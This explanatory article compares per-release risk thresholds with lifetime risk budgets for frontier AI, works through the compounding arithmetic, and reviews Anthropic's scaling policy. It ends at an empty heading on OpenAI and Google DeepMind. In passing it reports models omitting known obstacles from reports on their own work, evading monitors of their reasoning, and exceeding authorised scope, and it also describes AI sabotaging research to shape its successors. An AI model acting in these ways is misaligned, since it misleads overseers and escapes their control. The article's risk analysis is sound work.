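# Per-release risk thresholds and lifetime risk budgets for frontier AI

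## How developers and regulators decide whether an AI model is safe enough

Per-release risk thresholds and lifetime risk budgets are two rules for limiting the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe, such as mass death or an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A per-release threshold caps the risk from each new model, while a lifetime risk budget caps the total risk from a series of models. Developers have published policies on catastrophic risk since late 2023, but most of these policies base their limits on what a model can do and give no figure for acceptable risk.

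OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 but never released the version before it, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said in late September that it had held that version back because it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". The company also paused training of its most capable systems for a time, and resumed after cutting the models off from the internet.

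*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces OpenAI's safety ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra with comments. OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High, one level lower, for biology and chemistry. No earlier OpenAI release had been rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to advance AI research itself. In most tests of whether it follows its developers' intentions, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. It was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its own work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

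One question is whether the risk from GPT-6.2 Astra, with those safeguards in place, was low enough. Another is whether that risk, added to the risk OpenAI and other developers had already taken with earlier models, kept the total within an acceptable limit. A model whose own risk is acceptably small can still push the total over that limit.

### Releases and the documents around them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its day, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, and newer models have long since surpassed all of them. Any rule for frontier models therefore applies to one model after another.

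A release is the decision to make a model available to the public or to selected users, while internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that developed it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published a day after the GPT-6.2 release, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, it tests their alignment (whether they pursue what their developers intend) and monitors them closely. At external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. The distinction matters when counting risk because a model that is never released can still do harm from inside the company.

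A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Anthropic and OpenAI published the earliest ones in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies had one by June 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveyed the field. The Forum is an industry body whose members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their frameworks concentrate on harms that would be severe, fast or irreversible, that could plausibly happen, and that the model makes more likely than existing tools do. In practice, the frameworks have covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves, leaving most other AI problems to other policies. The Forum found no shared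 numerical definition of severity. Its rough guide is severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.

In a system card, a developer reports what it found about a particular model and which safeguards it applied. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on training data, internal deployment, biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement, safeguards and threat modelling (working out how someone could use the model to cause harm). In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model could help with known chemical and biological weapons but did not meet its threshold for novel ones. It released the model with the biological safeguards it already used on two earlier models. Besides judging the model's abilities, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", without giving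 a probability.

### Risk as likelihood and severity

In safety engineering, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and Koessler and colleagues use the word in this sense. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. A 1% yearly chance of a $500 million loss and a 0.001% yearly chance of a $500 billion loss both have an expected loss of $5 million a year, but few people would find them equally acceptable. Regulators who limit deaths usually avoid a single expected value. They set several pairs of likelihood and severity, with a lower permitted likelihood for accidents that kill more people. For a catastrophe, severity is already at the top of the scale, so only the probability is left to limit.

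A risk limit is only meaningful if it specifies which scenarios, what period and which harms it covers. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios, because each scenario is only a fraction of the overall risk. US regulators of commercial rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. They replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same total. Similarly, a limit for one month should be stricter than a limit for one year. Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months as a natural period for AI, but note that a terrorist group might need several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help, which a 12-month limit would miss. Whoever sets the limit also has to decide which harms count as caused by the model. One option is to count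 harm from its use or misuse and leave out indirect effects such as unemployment.

### Three kinds of threshold

Koessler and colleagues framed the later debate by separating three things that people had been calling thresholds. All three are values fixed in advance, above which a developer must do more to make a model safe, but each measures something different.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider has to evaluate it, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. A US executive order in force when Koessler and colleagues published their paper had a reporting requirement at 10²⁶. Developers can measure compute easily and forecast it early, but it is a weak indicator of how dangerous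 a particular model is. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. A model that helps scientists design medicines may also help terrorists design toxins, so developers run tests, known as model evaluations, to measure such abilities. Capability is a better proxy for risk than compute, but it is imperfect because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, whether they can get access, and how well society has prepared.

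A risk threshold is a stated limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be. For AI, a threshold might require that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a certain amount of damage rise by no more than a certain number of percentage points. A well-known threshold in United States aviation is that the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

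A company can use a risk threshold directly or indirectly. To use it directly, the company estimates the risk of a planned release and, if needed, adds safeguards until the estimate falls below the threshold. This is the usual practice in other industries. To use it indirectly, the company uses the risk threshold to set its capability thresholds. It builds risk models, which trace the steps from a model's abilities to an actual harm, and uses them to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down become the required ones. After that, the company needs only the results of model evaluations to make day-to-day decisions.

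Koessler and colleagues advised companies to use risk thresholds indirectly, to help set capability thresholds, and to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They gave this advice because risk estimates are poor. There are few past incidents to learn from, the reasons AI systems fail are not well understood, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate. They saw the main advantage of risk thresholds as addressing harm to society directly and fixing the acceptable level before anyone has a finished model to defend.

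The authors therefore advised that risk thresholds should inform decisions, not determine them. If a risk estimate exceeds the threshold, a company might have to run further evaluations or notify its board or a regulator, which could have a veto. A company might also keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimates call into question, if it has good reason to distrust the estimates or if the capabilities bring large benefits. The authors expected risk thresholds to carry more weight as estimates improve, and they considered regulators the most legitimate actors to set these thresholds.

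### What has changed since 2024

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that developers still most often express their criteria for acceptable risk as capability thresholds, and that these capture whether a harm is possible better than how probable it is. They also point to newer work that sets capability thresholds using quantitative risk tiers and modelled scenarios, much as the 2024 paper recommended. They consider how to tie the criteria to actual harms an open problem.

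The Frontier Model Forum describes two thresholds that frameworks now apply in sequence. The first, the enabling capability threshold, marks the abilities that could make extreme harm possible if the developer released the model without extra safeguards. If a model crosses it, the developer applies the second, the acceptable deployment threshold, to decide whether the model is safe enough to deploy or train further once safeguards are in place. The developer considers the model's abilities, the expected effect of the safeguards and the resilience of society, so the decision is close to a judgement of risk. The Forum concedes that such judgements are mostly qualitative and that any numbers tend to come from expert opinion. Developers also disagree on whether to measure risk against a fixed point in the past or against what other tools and models already make possible.

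Outside reviewers have been harsher about the missing numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The reviewers accepted that each of its capability thresholds worked as an implicit tolerance, but found its promises to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level vague and discretionary. They wanted the company to state a maximum level for each kind of risk, ideally as a probability and a severity.

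Legislation could make the question more pressing, because regulators would need some standard for judging whether a risk is acceptable. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments before new frontier models are trained or deployed internally. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that regulators could block a commercial release, or training and deployment inside the company, if they judged the risk unacceptable.

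### Risk tolerance and its indicators

The most detailed proposal for such a standard is *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI. They start from a risk tolerance, a level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. In its full form, the tolerance is a probability multiplied by a severity, per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they accept a described scenario with a numerical probability, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, and that developers should set and publish their own until then.

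Developers cannot directly measure a model's yearly probability of causing harm, so they have to translate a risk tolerance into something they can measure. Campos and colleagues do this with pairs of indicators. A key risk indicator is a proxy for danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill, and a key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as how often users get around them. Experts can estimate how scores relate to harm. For example, they might be asked which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large company by 10 percentage points.

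The tolerance and the two indicators depend on one another, and fixing any two determines the third. In an invented example from Campos and colleagues, a developer wants to keep the risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1% per year. If its model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to stay within that tolerance, or pause development if it cannot. Few safeguards currently exist for the gravest risks, so developers stay within their tolerance mainly by limiting what their models can do. Campos and colleagues want these measurements repeated throughout training and after release, because an AI system, unlike an aircraft, can cause harm before anyone puts it into service. They acknowledge that current methods cannot rigorously establish the numerical links between scores and harm.

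The risk tolerance is also called a risk "budget", which a developer may divide among kinds of risk. A company that wants better coding models, for example, might allocate more of it to cyber misuse and less to other dangers. When the tolerance is a yearly figure, a new budget begins each year, so it does not limit the total risk over many years.

### The two rules

A per-release threshold limits the risk of each release separately, without regard to earlier ones. A developer or regulator sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, estimates the probability that the new model would cause one with its safeguards in place, and permits the release if the estimate does not exceed the maximum. If the maximum were 0.1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, GPT-6.2 Astra could be released with an estimated risk of 0.08%, but at 0.2% it would have to wait for better safeguards. The risk from GPT-6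 Astra would not affect the decision, and the model after GPT-6.2 Astra would face the same 0.1% maximum.

A lifetime risk budget is a cap on the total probability of catastrophe from all the models that a developer, an industry or the world builds up to a stated end point. Even small risks add up over a long series of models, so each release uses up part of the budget. Whoever holds the budget compares the new model's estimated risk with the budget left after earlier releases. With an estimated risk of 0.08%, GPT-6.2 Astra could be released if the remaining budget were 0.3%, but not if it were 0.05%. This rule requires an agreed end point and a running record of the risk already taken, neither of which a per-release threshold needs.

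## What a per-release threshold and a lifetime budget each limit

Suppose a developer, or a whole industry, makes n releases before some agreed end point. Number them from 1 to n, and write pᵢ for the probability that release i causes a catastrophe with its safeguards in place, given that no earlier release has caused one. A per-release threshold p is the condition

pᵢ ≤ p, for every release i.

A per-release threshold does not depend on the number of models in a series, so the same threshold applies whether the series has three models or three hundred.

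A single pᵢ has to cover every harm that counts as a catastrophe, from an engineered pandemic to a loss of control over AI. Ziosi and colleagues point out that established practice in other fields sometimes allows a higher risk in one place if reductions elsewhere are at least as large. They find the methods for judging a frontier AI model's overall risk underdeveloped, and it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. The arithmetic below assumes that this has been settled and that each release has one risk figure.

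The probability P of a catastrophe somewhere in the series follows from the chance of getting through every release without one:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

A lifetime risk budget B is the condition P ≤ B. A long product is awkward for anyone who has to keep a running account, and logarithms turn it into a sum. The hazard of release i is hᵢ = −ln(1 − pᵢ), the cumulative hazard H is the sum of all the hazards, and P = 1 − e^(−H). The budget then becomes

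h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ ≤ −ln(1 − B).

The conversion changes small risks very little. A 1% risk becomes a hazard of 0.01005, and a 5% budget becomes an allowance of 0.0513. It changes large risks much more, so a 50% risk becomes a hazard of 0.69 and a 99% risk becomes a hazard of 4.6.

### How small risks compound

Twenty releases that each carry a 1% risk would all pass a 1% threshold, but their total risk is 18.2%. The chance of getting through all twenty is 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%. The total is slightly below 20% because a later release can only do harm if the earlier ones have gone well.

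Under a 5% budget, the same developer would have to stop much sooner. Five releases at 1% each bring the total risk to 4.9%, which leaves room for one more at about 0.1%. A sixth release at 1% would take the total to 5.9%. The developer could instead make ten releases at about 0.5% each, or twenty at about 0.26%.

A per-release threshold can enforce a lifetime budget if the number of releases, n, is fixed in advance. A threshold of 1 − (1 − B)^(1/n) then keeps the total risk at or below the budget B. For a 5% budget and twenty releases, that threshold is 0.26%. Without a limit on n, no threshold above zero keeps the total below any particular level. A 5% budget on its own would allow a single release with a 5% risk, provided there were no others. Someone who objects to large risks from single releases as well as to a large total would need both rules.

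### A ceiling on risk per month or year

A risk ceiling falls between a per-release threshold and a lifetime budget. It caps the risk in each period, regardless of how many releases the period includes, and resets at the start of the next. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by a group that forecasts AI progress, gives the example of a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month.

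A monthly ceiling on risk limits total risk only if the number of months is also limited. Over T months, a ceiling of c a month guarantees only that the total risk P ≤ 1 − e^(−cT). With c at 0.01, the bound is 11.3% after one year, 16.5% after 18 months and 45.1% after five years. A 5% limit renewed every year for ten years allows a total risk of 40%.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model of a regulated AI industry to calculate how much a risk ceiling and a deadline guarantee together. The model follows AI from the point where it fully automates software engineering to the point where it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the calibrated scenario, this takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a judgement Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. The regulator caps the industry's hazard at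 0.0492 a month and allows at most a year of delay, so development can last up to 30 months. Thirty months at the ceiling would add up to a 77.2% chance of catastrophe, slightly worse than the 75% for unregulated development.

The simulated risk under these limits is far lower. It is 8% under one policy that devotes a year to safety research before development resumes, because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the period and reaches it only at the end. Total risk can therefore be low under a ceiling, but the ceiling does not guarantee this. Gan concludes that a ceiling bounds the probability of catastrophe "only loosely" and that a budget for cumulative hazard would bound it directly.

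The length of the period a cap covers also matters. A cap of 0.12 a year and a cap of 0.01 a month allow the same total over whole years, but a developer under the yearly cap could use the entire 0.12 in one month. This difference would be serious if risk were concentrated in short periods. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the hazard rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. A hazard of 1.20 a month, held for a month, means about a 70% chance of catastrophe.

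### What counts as one release

A new model that carries a 1% risk would fail a per-release threshold of 0.5%. But its developer could release the same model in ten stages that each add a risk of 0.1%, first with few users and no tools, then with more users, longer running times and access to other software. All ten stages would pass the threshold, and the total risk would be 0.996%, almost the same as for a single release. A hundred stages at 0.01% would pass a threshold fifty times stricter.

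Splitting the release into ten stages gains the developer almost nothing under a lifetime budget, because the single release uses 0.01005 of the allowance and the ten stages together use 0.01000. A company that bundles ten small updates into one yearly release could fail a per-release threshold that each update would have passed, although the public faces the same total risk either way.

Staging a release lowers the risk of the later stages under either rule if the developer watches each stage closely and stops at the first sign of trouble. Staging is a loophole when the developer learns nothing between stages and would have gone ahead anyway.

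A threshold therefore needs a definition of a release that the developer cannot adjust afterwards. Bouke (2026) addresses the same problem on a smaller scale in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*. The paper models an AI agent that makes repeated attempts at a task, any of which might end in an action outside its authorised limits. To estimate the risk per attempt, Bouke requires researchers to define an attempt in advance and apply that definition identically across conditions. A model release is hard to define because new weights, wider access to old weights, a new set of tools and the start of internal deployment could each count. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra could be a new release or an update to GPT-6 Astra.

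A monthly risk ceiling doesn't require a definition of a release, but a developer can still stay under it by spreading risk over several months. Ten stages released in successive months, each adding at most 0.5% risk, would pass both a ceiling of 0.5% a month and a threshold of 0.5% per release.

### When releases share a cause

The formula for P is exact however the releases are connected, because each pᵢ is conditional on the earlier releases having gone well. An assessor who judges each model on its own may get quite different numbers, and the combined risk they imply depends on how the releases are connected.

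Suppose twenty models share a training method that has a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw. If the flaw exists, the first release causes a catastrophe, so a safe first release means the other nineteen models are harmless. Each model judged alone has a 1% risk, and the total risk is also 1% because all twenty fail or succeed together. Treating the models as independent gives a total of 18.2%, which is far too high.

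Bouke's general bounds for agents running in parallel also hold for releases. If each of N releases has a stand-alone risk F of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does lies between F and N × F (or 1, if N × F exceeds 1). If the releases fail independently, the chance is 1 − (1 − F)^N, which is within these bounds. The upper bound applies when no two releases would fail in the same circumstances.

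| Releases at 1% each | One shared cause | Independent | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 20 | 1% | 18.2% | 20% |
| 50 | 1% | 39.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% | 100% |

Real series of models probably fall between the columns. Bouke warns that independence is itself an assumption, because a common model, environment or difficulty can correlate runs that never communicate. Successive models from one company usually share much of their training data, methods and safeguards. If half of each model's 1% risk came from a shared flaw and half from causes unique to that model, the total risk from twenty releases would be about 10%.

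Shared uncertainty has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that controlling advanced AI is so hard that every release carries a 10% risk, and a 90% chance that releases carry none. Each model again has a stand-alone risk of 1%, but the total over twenty releases is 8.8%. Each safe release is evidence that releases carry no risk, so after five of them the risk of the sixth has fallen to about 0.6%. An assessor who kept assigning 1% to each release would overstate the total.

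Adding up stand-alone risks is therefore the cautious way to track a budget. It may make the holder stop too early, but not too late, as long as each estimate accounts for how earlier releases have changed the world. In the single-flaw case, for example, a 5% budget would run out after five releases although the true total never exceeded 1%. The condition on the estimates is easy to violate. The AI Futures Project worries that an AI used for research could sabotage it and align the next model to itself. An assessment of the next model that left out the earlier AI's role in building it would miss this danger, and the sum of such assessments would no longer be an upper bound on the total risk.

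### Danger that grows with time

So far we have treated each release as adding a one-time risk. Some risks work that way, but others accumulate for as long as a situation lasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, though EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* notes earlier mentions of it. An asteroid strike is a state risk. One is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because humanity will have been exposed for a year longer. A step risk comes from the transition to a new state, and its size does not generally depend on how long the transition takes.

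The EA Forum entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. Gan gives AI both kinds. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a certain ability in the world, where it can act against its developers' intentions, and it has more chances to do so the longer it is in use. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Leaving aside any safety research along the way, the cumulative hazard is

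H = (state hazard per month × months, added over all capability levels) + (the step hazards of all the advances).

Suppose a developer advances ten times, with a step hazard of 0.005 each time, and its models carry a state hazard of 0.002 a month while in use. The ten steps alone give a risk of 4.9%, which is within a 5% budget. With the state hazard included, the total risk is 7.1% if the series takes one year and 15.6% if it takes five. A tally with one entry per advance gives 4.9% in both cases.

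Counting releases captures step hazard fairly well when each release is a real advance, but it misses part of the state hazard. An assessor can include some state hazard in pᵢ by assuming that the model will be in use for, say, a year. If customers are still using it after three years, the estimate leaves out two years of exposure unless someone revises it. Counting releases also leaves out models that never reach the public. OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra and then held it back, so a record of releases would omit any step hazard from its training. A lifetime budget caps the total risk from every source, so it can include these hazards, but only if its holder records training runs and time in use as well as releases.

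Whether the speed of progress affects total risk depends on how much of the danger comes from the state of technology and how much from transitions. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) analyzes this question for technology as a whole. When danger comes only from the state of technology, moving faster along a fixed path can lower cumulative risk but not raise it, because society spends less time at each dangerous level. For danger that comes from transitions, the paper lets the hazard grow with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta), which nobody has measured for AI. If ζ is 1, each advance carries the same risk however quickly it comes, so counting advances is enough. A count would understate the risk of a fast series if ζ is above 1, because crowding advances together makes them more dangerous, and overstate it if ζ is below 1.

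Slower development also leaves more time for safety research, which can outweigh the extra exposure. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three competing companies pass through the dangerous period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. Half of the hazard at full speed is state hazard, and the companies are exposed to it for almost four times as long, but the safety knowledge they build up reduces both kinds of hazard. The result depends on an assumed productivity of safety research, and Gan presents the numbers as an illustration. The model still shows that a time limit or a release count cannot replace an estimate of the hazard.

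### Where the total stops

At a constant hazard of 0.01 a month, the chance that a catastrophe has happened passes 50% in just under six years and 99% after about 38 years. A lower constant hazard only delays this. If every release carried a risk of 0.1%, the cumulative risk would pass 50% at the 693rd release. If the hazard never falls, H grows without limit and P approaches 100%, so the risk eventually exceeds any lifetime budget below 100%.

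Trammell and Aschenbrenner turn this into a condition for long-term survival. Civilisation has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the total area under its hazard curve, over all future time, is finite. Freezing technology at its present level would not meet this condition, because the present hazard would continue forever. They also imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924, when the hazard may have been much lower than now. People would live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards again, and if this were repeated enough times, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

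A falling hazard is not always enough either. If the hazard starts at 0.01 a month and halves every year, H never exceeds 0.24 and the total risk stays below 21.3%. If it instead falls in proportion to 1/t, so that the second month has half the hazard of the first and the third month has a third, H grows without limit. It grows so slowly, though, that the total risk after a thousand years would be about 9.5%. The theorem is about infinite time, so a regulator setting a budget for the next few decades could accept a hazard that doesn't meet its condition.

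In practice, a budget needs either an end point or a good reason to expect the hazard to fall quickly. A fixed date, such as the end of 2035, is easy to administer, but it leaves out danger from models that are still in use afterwards, and a developer might wait for the next budget. Both of Gan's papers use a capability milestone instead and count hazard only until AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan assumes the danger ends there, for example because such an AI, if it is still under control, can help to align its successors. If that assumption is wrong, a trajectory could stay within its budget until the milestone and face most of its risk afterwards. Gan finds that delay late in the period usually does little good in the model, but helps when the danger continues past the milestone, because knowledge gained at the end then makes everything that follows safer.

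An end point may also be an event whose timing is uncertain, such as the discovery of a reliable way to control advanced AI. Bouke's formulas for agents apply here by analogy. An agent's run can end in an escape from its limits or harmlessly, such as by finishing the task or stopping safely. If the hazards are constant, the eventual chance of escape is the escape hazard divided by the sum of all hazards that end the run. If catastrophe has a 1% chance each month and a safe resolution has a 4% chance, the eventual probability of catastrophe is 20%, even with no time limit. To keep it at 5%, the monthly chance of a safe resolution would have to be 19 times that of catastrophe.

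### Other budgets and caps

"Risk budget" has other meanings in the literature. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for continual monitoring of AI risk, sets maximum allowable risks for a system's datasets, hardware and models and adds them up to a total budget. The organisation then checks at every instant how much of the budget each component is using. Because this total covers the parts of one system at one time, a system could stay within budget every day for years while the cumulative probability of catastrophe kept rising.

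A safety budget can also be set in computing power instead of risk. The AI Futures Project suggests, as one of its options, requiring companies to devote at least 25% of their computing power to safety research whose results they publish, and at least 70% to serving customers. Auditors can check these shares more easily than a probability of catastrophe, but a company could meet the requirement in full and the risk would still depend on how well the research works. Gan models a version of the rule that lengthens the dangerous period from 18 to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, the longer exposure raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Across ten variants of the model in which research is productive, the same kind of rule lowers the probability by between 15 and 71 percentage points.

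Compute caps, too, limit an input. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network, on the grounds that computing power is much easier to control than the abilities of complex software. Such a cap may well prevent the most dangerous steps, but it does not limit how many models developers train below it, how long they keep them in use or how much they improve them by other means, all of which add to cumulative hazard. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk, would combine a global compute cap with a separate requirement that companies developing powerful systems present evidence that their models keep extinction risk below an acceptable threshold. Because the evidence concerns particular models, even the two measures together would not limit the models' total risk.

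## Why current safety frameworks assess one model at a time

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain no cap on the total probability of catastrophe from a series of models, and neither do the frontier AI rules of the EU, California and New York. Under most of these frameworks and rules, a company's duties begin when it wants to release a particular model or has one that looks more capable than any it has tested before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The common elements include commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready, and timetables for testing a model during training, before deployment and after deployment. These commitments and timetables apply to individual models.

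Anthropic has moved furthest from assessing one model at a time, and its policy changes show how far a framework can broaden its assessments without limiting total risk.

### Anthropic's policy up to version 2.2

In September 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite, turned this promise into a procedure for each model. It set capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon, and paired each threshold with safeguards that Anthropic expected to bring the risk back to an acceptable level.

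Anthropic first compared each new model with the last one that had gone through full testing. The new model needed full testing if it had at least four times the "effective compute", a measure that accounts for both computing power and algorithmic improvements, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had built up. Otherwise Anthropic had to do nothing more unless the officer responsible for the policy ordered full testing.

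Because each new model was compared with the last fully tested model, not the previous one, a company could not avoid testing by taking small steps. Suppose each new model had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The first three would have 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 times the effective compute of the tested model and would need no full assessment, but the fourth would have 5.1 times as much and would need one. This is a kind of running total of capability, not risk. The full assessment would establish how close the fourth model was to a threshold, and the risk from the previous three would not affect the result.

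In a full assessment, Anthropic had to map the most likely routes to catastrophe and show that the model lacked the skills those routes required. It tested versions without safety training, because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. It also had to give testers the resources of a realistic attacker and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. If Anthropic could not show that the model was well below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

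The consequences also applied to particular models. If the required safeguards were not ready and no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would either withdraw the model and offer a less capable one, or delete the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up). It would also pause training any model of equal or greater ability until its security met the standard.

### What changed in version 3.0

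Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced most of this. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. It also dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), firm commitments to delay development apply only in certain situations that depend on what competitors are doing, though the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

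The new centrepiece is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. Each report covers every model that Anthropic has publicly deployed as of a coverage date, which is at most 30 days before publication. It also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally if they could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those in an earlier report. These include any model that does fully autonomous research on a large scale.

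For each kind of threat, Anthropic estimates the absolute risk, meaning the risk left after its safeguards. It then gives an overall risk assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. In each report, Anthropic must also describe where its safeguards departed from the previous report and review decisions to deploy models internally made since then.

Anthropic still assesses some models individually. It must publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed. Version 3.4 also requires Risk Report assessments to cover each model in scope, although Anthropic can group similar models.

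In April, Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated AI research, and in May it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, introduced the coverage date. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page in November was the August Risk Report, so Anthropic had apparently not replaced version 3.4 by then.

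### Why a Risk Report is not a running total

A Risk Report assesses all the models in use together, which matters for state hazard. If a company has five models in service at once, separate assessments may not account for the public's exposure to all five. But a report describes the risk as of its coverage date and does not carry forward the risk from earlier periods, and the policy sets no maximum for the total across periods.

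Suppose a developer publishes a report every six months, and each time its models carry a 0.5% chance of catastrophe over the following six months. The eleventh report would have the same conclusion as the first, perhaps that the risk is low and the benefits justify it, even though the developer would already have used almost all of a 5% lifetime budget.

Some provisions do connect one report to the next. Anthropic commits to making a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes in its safeguards do not significantly increase risk. Like a risk ceiling, this limits the risk at any one time, but a constant risk still adds up. Anthropic also reviews its past decisions, but it does so to judge whether they were reasonable, not to deduct their risk from a budget.

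These assessments use past releases mainly as evidence about the next model. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, cites the company's experience with earlier models as one reason to think that its current models have no severe hidden misalignment. This is legitimate, since a safe release can be evidence that the next one is safer. But a long record of releases without a catastrophe then lowers the risk estimate for the next model, while the report does not record the risks taken in earlier releases. Anthropic describes Risk Reports as quantifying risk across its deployed models, but the August report states its main claims in words that are hard to add up, for example that unknown severe misalignment is "very unlikely".

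The scope rule may also leave out harm that outlasts the model that caused it. Anthropic lists sabotage by AI systems among its threats, including a model that manipulates the training of its successors and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. Once Anthropic has withdrawn that model, the next report no longer has to cover it.

One part of the policy does measure a series of models. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress. The second condition requires two years' worth of progress in one year, measured against both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial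 part of the increase.

According to Zinner, Anthropic judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. A day later, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true because the filing concerned the direction of the company's research rather than one model.

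METR, an outside reviewer, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of two. However, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by that date.

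These measurements show that a developer can assess a trajectory it considers dangerous. However, Anthropic measures how fast capability grows. The policy responds to faster growth with stronger security, outside review and closer monitoring of internal work, but it does not limit the total risk from the faster series of models.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

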